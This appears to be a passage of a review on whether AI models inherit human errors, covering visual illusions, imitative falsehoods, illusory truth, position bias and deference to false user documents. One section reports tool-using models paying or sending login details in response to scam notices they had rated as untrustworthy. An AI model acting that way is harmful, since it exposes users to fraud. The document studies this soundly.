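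Some evidence suggests that illusions can mislead the visual processing of simpler networks. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of tests for comparing networks with human vision, notes that even fish show the Müller-Lyer illusion and that researchers found a rough version of it in the convolutional networks VGG-19 and ResNet-101. These networks learned to label photographs, so they had no descriptions of illusions to repeat.

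Recognition is easiest to see when the picture lacks what the model is asked to judge. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 the arrowheads with no lines between them and asked whether the two black lines were equal. GPT-5 answered every time that they were.

It is harder to detect when a model is repeating people's descriptions of an illusion, because its answers then depend on the fins exactly as people's do. This would also be the clearest case of an inherited error, whereas the error would be convergent if the drawing misled the model's own processing. If the model recognises the picture and still gives the old answer after the drawing has changed, the error is a training-data artefact, as it was with the riddles.

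### Three hundred new drawings

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tried to separate these routes with 300 new drawings of 25 classic illusions. Each illusion came in a normal version, a reversed version and a control. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the reversed version swaps the fins, so the other line should look longer, and the control has no fins. Some controls contained a real 10% difference, to check that the models could see one.

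Each image came with eight kinds of instruction. In the case of two lines, one above the other, they were:

1. a false statement that the line people see as shorter is slightly longer, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"
2. the neutral question "Which line looks longer?"
3. the same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances
4. the physical question "Which line is actually longer?"
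5. the question about looks, after telling the model that the picture is an illusion
6. the same, after telling it what kind of illusion
7. the same, after telling it the illusion's name
8. the same, after telling it that the lines are equal.

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, each with and without thinking before answering. Using three wordings of each instruction and 16 repetitions, Watanabe collected 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers in each of the four settings, or 460,800 in all.

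A raw count of illusion answers would be misleading, because a model might simply prefer the word "top", and "even so" invites it to name a side. For the 13 illusions that involve a choice between two sides, Watanabe therefore used a direction measure:

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming either side

Suppose the illusion favours the top line in the normal drawing and the bottom line in the reversed one, and a model gives ten answers for each. If it always answers "top", ten of its 20 answers match the illusion, so D is 0.5. If it answers "top" nine times and "bottom" once for the normal drawing, then "bottom" seven times, "top" twice and "same" once for the reversed one, D is (9 + 7) / 19 = 0.84. A value near 1 means the answers follow the fins. D leaves out "same" answers, so a model that nearly always answers "same" can still have a high D based on a handful of other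 answers.

The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the rate of illusion answers on the controls from the rate on the illusions. A model scores zero if it says "yes" equally often to both.

When asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. The models gave it far more often when asked how the picture looked. Even when told the truth first, they still gave it 71% to 89% of the time across the four settings. For questions about looks, only the warning about appearances made the illusion answer less common.

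With thinking on, Sonnet's average D after it was told the truth was 0.85. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, it was 1.00 with or without thinking. Haiku without thinking averaged only 0.55, so its many illusion answers mostly reflected a bias toward one side or label.

Sonnet also usually named the side of an illusion that people see as larger, even when falsely told that the other side was larger. On controls, the same kind of false statement usually led it to say that the named side looked larger.

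### When the control gets the same answer

In Sonnet's best setting, with thinking on, 16 of the 25 illusions had an effect that followed the stimulus after the model had been told the truth. For Haiku without thinking, six did. For several others, the answer was the same for the controls as for the illusions.

In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs, each missing a wedge, make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe's control turns the wedges outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. With the neutral question, Sonnet reported it more often on the control than on the illusion. The Ouchi pattern seems to move because its centre and surroundings run in different directions. When both ran in the same direction, the models still said that it moved at least 94% of the time. In a trial before the main experiment, summaries of the models'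 thinking included the illusion's name and usual answer before the models gave their own answers, which is consistent with them recognising the pictures.

The rotating snakes illusion consists of rings of coloured segments that seem to turn, in a direction that depends on the order of light and dark. People see the control version as still, but in all four settings the answer was nearly always that it was turning too. When Sonnet had thinking on and named a direction for the real illusion, 99% of its answers matched the direction people see, so it must have used the order of the segments as well as recognising the figure from its overall look.

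The direction measure can rule out recognition as the whole explanation, but it can't show whether the figure misled the model's processing or the model repeated a description it had learnt. A model that has learnt the rule about open fins and detects which line has them will also score 1.00. Watanabe accepts that the answers may reflect what models have learnt about how people describe such figures. Answering that the top line *looks* longer also isn't a mistake when people see it that way.

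The near-perfect answers about physical facts are also less impressive than they seem. The lines in the illusion drawings were always equal, so "same" was both the correct answer and the well-known answer to the illusion. Lines of different lengths appeared only in controls without the misleading elements. The experiment therefore doesn't show what Sonnet would answer if the lines had both fins and different lengths.

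Watanabe tested no people and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research. Some of the drawings may not fool people much. Sonnet's D for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, was about 0.5. Without human answers to the same drawings, nobody can tell whether Sonnet missed the illusion or the drawings produced only a weak one.

### How people answer

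Studies that compare models with humans often take the human answers from only a few people. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 versions of four early vision-language models with the answers people would be expected to give. The researchers wrote and checked these answers themselves, without outside participants.

One task showed two identical objects, first on their own and then in surroundings that make them look different. A model counted as human-like if it answered "same" for the first picture and "different" for the second. On average, models did this 15.6% of the time and answered "same" for both 35.4% of the time. The rest of the time, they failed even on the plain picture or gave an unusable answer. Larger models tended to be more human-like. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning patterns from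 data made by people who see illusions. That would make the error inherited, but the study didn't vary the data to test this.

*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,051 images, but its human score is the average of only two people. On true-or-false questions about classic illusions, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time and the two people 91%. The gap was larger on questions about 19 "trap" images, which resemble famous illusions but have different physical properties. GPT-4o got half of these questions right, no better than guessing, and the people got all of them right. Two people are enough to show that the traps aren't hard to spot, but not to estimate how often people in general fall for the illusions.

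In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample of 52 people. They asked both people and models what is actually the case in each picture and how it appears, and took people's most common answer as the human answer. They removed the Ponzo illusion from the test because one drawing of it fooled only 29% of participants. Watanabe's drawings never had such a check.

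People's most common answer about the physical fact was wrong for six of the remaining 16 illusions they were shown. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the illusions in the full set and Claude 3.5 for 61%, compared with 62.5% for the human answers. On this evidence alone, the models seemed to understand illusions about as well as people do.

### Illusions that are not there

Tomer Ullman, who devised the transparent-container test, had already given a reason to doubt that models see illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024), he took ten famous figures and removed the illusion from each. His Müller-Lyer figure had lines of plainly different lengths, and his version of the duck-rabbit picture showed an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini still treated most of these pictures as illusions, for example by answering that the lines only seemed to differ. When the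 prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they did so for nearly all of them.

The three models also said some of the control pictures were illusions, although these were simple pictures meant only to check that a model could answer the question. Five other models did poorly in general, so we can learn little from their answers. As with his altered false-belief stories, Ullman assumed people would find the pictures obvious and didn't test anyone.

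This time, Shinozaki and colleagues found that the assumption held for their own set of fake illusions, as people's most common answer was correct for every one. In one fake, the left circle really is larger than the right, but both keep the rings of smaller or larger circles that make equal circles look different in the famous version. The researchers then tested each model only on fakes of the illusions it had got entirely right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14% of these fakes, and Claude 3.5 for none. The models usually said correctly which circle appeared larger, but also said that the two were actually equal.

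Removing the surrounding circles and other misleading elements raised GPT-4o's score on the fakes from 14% to 52%, so much of its trouble came from elements that made the pictures look like famous illusions. Claude 3.5 improved only to 12%. Recognition cannot be the main reason for its failure, because it still failed when there was little left to recognise. It may just have had a strong tendency to call two shapes the same.

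Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with 27 illusions and 15 newer models. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both when asked whether two things were the same and when asked whether they were different. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models. In the altered pictures, the feature that was equal in the original really differs.

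| | Famous illusion | Altered illusion | Plain picture, no difference | Plain picture, real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |

GPT-5 almost always gave the famous answer, even though it could detect about half of the differences in plain pictures. Opus lost about 40 percentage points with or without the misleading elements, so much of its difficulty was probably in comparing the shapes. Haiku did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the famous ones. Recognition evidently matters more for some models and figures than for others. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, was right on 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer pictures but on none of the altered circle pictures.

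Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore what they knew and judge only from the picture. GPT-5's score on altered illusions of size rose from 2% to 66%, so it could see many of the differences it had been missing. Its score on the famous versions fell from 98% to 14%, although it still scored 100% on equal shapes without the misleading elements. Those elements were now leading it to judge equal shapes as unequal, as they do with people.

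This could mean that the illusion misleads GPT-5's image processing and that recognising the picture had hidden the effect. But the instruction to rely on direct perception might also have made GPT-5 describe how the picture looks to people. GPT-5 was asked only whether the shapes were the same, so its answers don't show whether the shape it judged larger is the one that looks larger to people.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably prevent these errors. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test of 1,004 questions about illusions and other odd pictures, found that step-by-step reasoning often made models less accurate. In Watanabe's experiment, too, reasoning made the models' answers about appearance follow the illusion more closely.

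### Illusions without words

Networks trained only on images offer a cleaner test of whether a model can show an illusion without learning from human descriptions of it. In 2019, Gomez-Villa and colleagues studied networks of this kind that had been trained to remove noise or blur from photographs. The networks got brightness and colour wrong much as people do.

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, looked for a similar effect with motion. They trained PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video and learns from the difference between its prediction and the real frame, on videos from cameras worn on the caps of visitors to Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes illusion as consecutive video frames and measured the movement between the frames it predicted next.

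In the network's predictions, each ring turned in the direction people see, including when one picture contained four rings. The network predicted almost no movement for control rings that look still to people. The effect appeared only after about 400,000 frames of training, whereas the network could predict the turning of a real propeller after about 40,000. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) later reported that such networks clearly separated a group of illusions from other pictures in a set of 1,500.

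These results show that human descriptions aren't necessary for a human-like illusion. They support Yang and colleagues' explanation that people and networks share illusions because both have to extract useful information from limited and ambiguous images, and so arrive at similar shortcuts. An illusion that arises this way would be a convergent error.

However, a basic property of motion detection may be enough to produce the Rotating Snakes illusion, without prediction. In *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020) obtained the illusion from a much simpler model, which adds up the outputs of standard motion detectors whose responses level off as the signal gets stronger. The model also predicts a weak illusion in the opposite direction for certain shades of grey, which people do see.

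### Where the networks depart from people

The match with human vision weakens on closer examination. In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) confirmed that a PredNet trained by Watanabe's group predicted the correct rotation. They then trained ten more networks with the same design on the same videos, each from different random starting values and with twice as many frames of training as the original. Four predicted that the rotating snakes would turn in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak movement or no rotation.

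People also vary in how they see these illusions, so variation among the networks doesn't by itself make them unlike people. In an early study of a related illusion, 41% of participants saw no movement, saw movement in the opposite direction from the majority, or saw the direction change. A grey version of the rotating snakes gives clearer evidence of a difference. It works well on people, but neither the original network nor any of the ten new ones predicted that it would turn. Ten more networks trained only on grey videos also failed, so unfamiliarity with grey pictures can't explain the result.

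The networks also seemed to respond to a different feature than people do. When a bar shades gradually from light to dark, people see it drift in a direction that depends on brightness, not on the background. The original network predicted movement towards whichever end contrasted more with the background, and the new ones tended to do the same, though less strongly. A network can therefore reproduce an illusion for different reasons than people experience it.

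A human-like response inside a network may not affect its output, either. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) examined six networks that generate images by removing noise. Several had learned only from pictures of churches, bedrooms or faces, with no text. In all six, some internal layers responded differently to two identical regions that look different to people. The effect was weaker in three networks trained to classify images or do similar tasks.

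In one of the image generators, switching off 140 of the units that responded to the illusion cut the signal in a later layer by 44%, compared with about 5% for random units. But when the researchers copied activity produced by the illusion into the generator as it processed a picture without the illusion, the output didn't measurably change in any of the designs they tried. This differs from the restoration networks, whose finished pictures did shift.

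The effect appeared in networks with quite different designs, so Ranka and Chopra conclude that the training objective matters more than the network design. But the networks also learned from different pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the influence of the objective.

None of this shows that a vision-language model reaches its answers the way these simpler networks do. Training on human judgements can also produce illusions in a network. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kubota and colleagues trained convolutional networks to match people's responses to illusions, and the networks sometimes exaggerated the illusions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has had the chance to learn from both ordinary pictures and people's accounts of illusions.

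An illusion that nobody has described would help to distinguish seeing an illusion from recognising the picture. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) reports that researchers can use networks like PredNet to make new illusions that work on people. If a vision-language model could identify which way people see such a pattern move, it could not be repeating a description of that picture. The pattern would also have to break the published rules about light and dark segments, or the model could infer the answer from those rules.

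## Do models fall for false claims the way people do?

People mostly describe optical illusions correctly, but much else that they write is false, and models learn from that too. Researchers say that a model is "susceptible" to false claims in four different senses, and a result about one says little about the others. Take the popular belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis:

- A model may repeat the belief when someone asks about knuckles, because it learned the belief in training.
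- It may rate the belief as more likely to be true after meeting it several times in a conversation.
- It may know the right answer but abandon it when the user supplies a passage arguing for the belief.
- It may act on a false message, for example by paying a bogus clinic for an arthritis test.

### Misconceptions learned in training

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They call a model's false answer an *imitative falsehood* if the training text makes that answer likely. Models also give false answers that their training text doesn't make likely. For example, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123. A model that predicts text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but more imitative falsehoods.

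As predicted, the largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a medium-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The choice of questions could have produced part of this pattern. To select 437 of them, Lin and colleagues discarded any question that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that played no part in the selection, showed the same trend. Larger models did better than smaller ones on control questions, which were made by changing one to three words in the originals to turn them into ordinary trivia. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The models therefore struggled mostly because of the questions' subject matter rather than their wording.

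The best model answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful. When answers also had to be informative, the model scored 21% and the person 87%.

Imitative falsehoods are the best-known evidence that models inherit human errors, and the evidence is strong for superstitions and health myths. But some imitative falsehoods aren't inherited errors. GPT-3 also answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. That claim can be common in text without anyone believing it, so the mistake is better described as a training-data artefact. Lin and colleagues also didn't test inheritance directly by retraining a model without the misconceptions.

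Later models do far better. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, released in 2024, chose the right answer to 94.8% of 484 TruthfulQA questions. Four small open models scored between 68% and 81%. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the questions came from a set that GPT-4 could answer easily and had been public for years. The scores are also multiple-choice, so they can't be compared directly with the 58%, but no model did significantly better than guessing on the original multiple-choice version.

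### Does repetition make a claim seem truer?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, participants read statements that few of them could check, such as "Orchids grew wild on every continent," and rate how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements, and the old ones score higher.

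An earlier analysis of 51 studies put the average illusory truth effect at between 0.39 and 0.50 standard deviations, depending on the method. Ye, Attali and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) and estimated it at 0.37. Their estimate is lower partly because they corrected for a shortage of small studies with weak or negative results. The effect can appear after minutes, weeks or even months, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021) and found that perceived truth kept rising with repetition.

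The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues found a much smaller effect when participants had judged the statement's truth the first time they saw it (0.10) than when they had done an unrelated task (0.42). General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Specific indications that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, reversed the effect on average.

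Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 1,000 people and to 1,000 simulated participants played by a version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 new statements. Each participant rated 32 of them for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were), then rated another 32, half of which were repeats. If r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ its average when repeated, they fitted the line

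r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

where 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale. The offset is the change for a statement that starts in the middle, and the tilt shows whether the change depends on the starting point. For truth, people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15. A doubtful statement that started at 2.5 therefore rose by 0.26 + 0.15 = 0.41, while a more plausible one that started at 4.5 rose by only 0.11. GPT-3 had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18, so the same statements rose by 0.72 and 0.36.

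Repetition did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment for either people or GPT-3, and it did not raise truth ratings if they had also judged truth the first time. Yet people and GPT-3 often disagreed about which statements were true. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the maximum truth rating of 6, while people gave it 2.

### Four models, four patterns

Newer models don't reliably behave like GPT-3. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small models, and no people, on the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, either for truth or for one of the other three qualities. The researchers collected 336,000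 ratings by repeating this with different surrounding posts and settings.

The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

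Bouleimen and colleagues consider only Gemma a good match for people, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any of its other ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, which looks like a general preference for familiar material. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change significantly.

Even Gemma resembles people only loosely. In Griffin and colleagues' experiment, repetition raised people's ratings of truth only, whereas Gemma also rated repeated statements as clearly more important and more cheerful. Gemma's rise of almost a full point can't be compared directly with the human effect, which may look much smaller, because Gemma had been shown the statement five times and people only once. Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts also accounted for about a quarter of the variation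 in ratings, as much as differences between the statements.

All four models learned from human writing. If that were enough to pass on the illusory truth effect, all four should show it, unless later training removed it from some of them. The models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison can't identify why their results differ. Where the effect does appear, it could have developed independently rather than been inherited from people. A repeated sentence is easier for a person to read and for a model to predict, and that ease could make either more likely to judge the sentence true.

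### Repetition in memory, in a prompt and in a corpus

In these experiments, people and models retain a repeated claim in very different ways. A person keeps some trace of first encountering the claim, often without remembering its source, and that trace can still influence their judgement weeks later. For a model, the earlier text stays in the prompt word for word, so attention can draw on it directly. The text normally leaves no trace once the conversation ends, because a prompt doesn't change the network's weights.

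GPT-3 could not have shown any effect of repetition if the second prompt had included nothing from the first round of ratings, so Griffin and colleagues began it with a list of the statements GPT-3 had already rated. The matching results show that repetition shifts both people's and GPT-3's ratings in the same direction, but they are weak evidence of a shared mechanism because people got no such list.

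Repetition in a training corpus has a lasting effect on the network. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 further on the statements instead of putting them in the prompt, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school. Further training is also closer to how models pick up the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. People who rely on familiarity are misusing a clue that is often helpful, while a model that learns to repeat a widespread claim is doing what pretraining rewards. A model could therefore repeat many popular myths but show no illusory truth effect in a conversation, or show the effect but repeat few myths.

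### When the user supplies the false claim

A model may also abandon a correct answer when given an argument for a wrong one. Han and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. One question was which state was the first in the United States. The answer is Delaware, but the paragraph argued for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. The researchers measured how often a model switched to the paragraph's answer on questions it had first got right.

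The researchers compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, a part of post-training. The paragraph appeared either in a message from the user or in an earlier message from the assistant, the model's own role in the conversation. The table gives the percentage of known answers the models abandoned on one set of questions taken from real web searches.

| | User's message, before tuning | User's message, after tuning | Assistant's message, before tuning | Assistant's message, after tuning |
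|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52 | 77 | 66 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 92 | 66 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 84 | 62 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 85 | 79 | 86 |

Before post-training, all four models yielded more often to the assistant's message than to the user's. Afterwards, all except Qwen yielded more often to the user's. Every model also became more likely to accept a false paragraph from the user, on this set of questions and on the two others. The comparison is between versions of the same model, so it points to post-training as the cause of the increase. But the models were already fairly easy to mislead before then, so the problem didn't start with post-training.

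This test arguably measures obedience in part, because the instructions told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document". Han and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On the same questions, GPT-4o switched about 69% less often and GPT-4o mini about 20% less often, while the small open models barely changed. GPT-4o, at least, could often give the correct answer once the instructions allowed it to disagree with the document. No people took this test, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed the document as often.

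A false medical claim may reach a model in a clinical note or a social media post, the two settings Omar and colleagues covered in a 2026 benchmark in *The Lancet Digital Health*. A user's request can also contain the false claim. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models will write false medical content on request even when they have the knowledge to recognize that the request makes no sense.

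### Predicting what people will believe

Some researchers use models as stand-ins for people in surveys about misinformation. For this use, a model has to predict who tends to believe false claims, whatever its own answers would be. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) compared models with real respondents to three surveys: 486 Americans on public health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. They gave each model a respondent's profile and asked it to answer as that person. Both the people and the models rated how accurate each claim was and how willing they would be to share it. One of the claims was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

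The models' answers were moderately correlated with people's, but they were far more predictable. Among people, belief in a claim and willingness to share it correlated at 0.61, 0.42 and 0.34 in the three surveys, since people also share things they doubt. In the answers simulated for the same profiles, the correlations were 0.93, 0.96 and 0.75. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 58% to 87% in the simulated ones.

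Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models before making these comparisons. Averaging removes random variation, so it probably accounts for some of the tidiness. It can't easily explain why the models relied heavily on the attitudes and behaviour in a profile, such as trust in science, and almost ignored personal networks, such as whom someone discussed things with. In the human data, both attitudes and networks helped to predict belief and sharing.

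One possible reason is that people write more about how misinformation relates to trust in science than about how it relates to personal networks. Choi and colleagues found passages in an open training corpus that often connected misinformation with trust in science, social media use and health literacy. They searched only one corpus and didn't change any model's training, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, the distortion comes from the training data, because the models learned what people write about gullibility, which differs from how gullible people behave.

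An older comparison shows a similar exaggeration. Griffin and colleagues had GPT-3 repeat a survey that 7,286 people in 15 countries had taken. The survey used a mock news article predicting economic decline. Blaming immigrants for the decline made the article slightly *less* persuasive to people, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, which the original researchers had not expected. GPT-3's responses showed an effect in the same direction, but almost eight times as large, at 0.93 points.

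Attitudes are still useful for prediction. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which claims individual people had judged to be true in two existing studies. Giving the models demographic facts about a person, such as age group or education, made the predictions worse on average. Adding the typical beliefs of that person's group improved them, from 57% to 66% correct in one study and from 89% to 91% in the other. These figures are for whichever type of belief worked best, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

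### Acting on a message the model distrusts

Models that can use tools may act on false claims as well as repeat them. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 resembled familiar scams and asked for payments or login details. The other 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to do what the notice said, and they had simulated tools for making payments, filling in web forms, sending messages and changing a calendar. People checked the notices but didn't take the test.

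The table gives the percentage of notices for which the models carried out the requested action. "Distrusted" notices are false ones that the model had rated 3 or lower.

| | False, no rating first | False, rated first | Distrusted | False, with warning | Genuine | Genuine, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
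| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they distrusted. These figures are hard to interpret because a model couldn't check whether, for example, a meeting had really moved. The four open models acted on 93% to 99% of the notices about schedules and similar matters. Gemini refused every request for payments or login details but acted on 48% of the others, although it gave those an average credibility of only 1.7. It seems to have responded more to how dangerous the action looked than to whether the notice was true. The scoring also didn't record whether a model warned the user while carrying out the request.

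Just asking the models for a rating made them safer. Without that step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average, and 27 points more common for payments and login details. People are also less affected by repetition if they judged a statement's truth when they first encountered it. The two results concern different behaviour, but both mean that a researcher who asks about truth may change how the model or person responds afterwards.

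Kanaan and colleagues then varied the request and the notice separately. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and completion of genuine tasks fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the credibility ratings by about a point but reduced harmful actions by only five percentage points. The user's instruction therefore mattered much more than how credible the model rated the notice, which makes simple gullibility a poor explanation. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes models defer more to the user.

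A short warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. Gemini had the largest drop in harmful actions, from 29% to 7%, but also the largest drop in completion of genuine tasks, from 89% to 48%. Longer warnings that included examples of misleading messages and explained what was wrong with them did no better than the short one.

Training worked better than warnings, but it had limits. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama and the smaller Gemma on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the right action. They tested the models on 204 real attacks taken from scam text messages and fact-checkers' archives. When the models rated each message first, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama and from 87% to 16% for Gemma. Llama still completed 97% of genuine requests, but Gemma's rate dropped from 98% to 84%.

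For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of both models only on genuine notices and the right actions. These copies became more likely to act on the attacks: Llama did so 97% of the time and Gemma 99%. Training a model to carry out legitimate requests was enough to make it carry out harmful ones, even with no false claims in the added data. The mixed training protected the models less when they didn't rate the messages first. The rate of harmful actions was then 44% for Gemma and 71% for Llama, and Llama's results varied so much between training runs that its benefit may not be real.

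## Why do models miss the middle of a long text?

Models can overlook correct information in a prompt, particularly in the middle of a long text. People have a similar weakness when they memorise lists. Models may have inherited this error from people, but there are other possible explanations, which makes it a useful test case.

When people study a list of words and then recall as many as they can, they remember the first and last words best. A graph of recall against list position, which psychologists call the *serial-position curve*, is therefore U-shaped. The advantage for early words is called *primacy*, and the advantage for late words is called *recency*. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) gives a common explanation: people process the first words more deeply, and the last ones are still in short-term memory when recall begins.

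In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found a similar curve in language models. They gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Models did best when it was near the start or the end. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle. This "lost in the middle" effect is one form of *position bias*, in which the order of information affects a model's accuracy even though that order is arbitrary.

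### How much of the effect remains

Li and colleagues repeated the test on eight newer models. They put the document with the answer in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place among 20, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, and reasoning before answering flattened DeepSeek's curves. Gaps of two or three points could partly be due to chance. The test was also fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were picked at random and most had little to do with the question.

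Multiple-choice questions produce a different pattern, where models tend to do best when the correct option comes first. Examples in the prompt can make this much worse. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 15 points depending on which of the four options was correct, and by 57 points when the prompt began with five solved examples. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by about four points without examples and about two with them.

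Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found far larger failures when the surrounding text was more confusing. They put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt padded with other text. When the padding was 64,000 tokens of solved maths problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end but 8% of those in the middle. DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasoned before answering, solved 98% in both positions. Three of four newer models also did about equally well in both. But when the padding was maths problems without solutions, all four newer models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt's length.

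These failures may come more from confusing the problem with its neighbours than from overlooking it. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. A problem at the end of a prompt is also the natural one to answer. With ordinary prose as filler, three of the five models did about equally well in the middle and at the end at every length. Zhang and colleagues did not test the start of the prompt, so their results can't show whether the curve is U-shaped.

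The effect also depends on the task. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list and whether models followed it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research in which some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end. Any explanation therefore has to account for why the tendency varies widely and why some models nearly avoid it.

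### A U-shape before training

One explanation is that the U-shape comes from the model's structure. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that it is already there when the network's weights are random, before any training. The argument depends on two parts of the design: the causal mask, which hides later tokens, and *residual connections*, which add each layer's input to its output, so that a token keeps some of its own earlier content.

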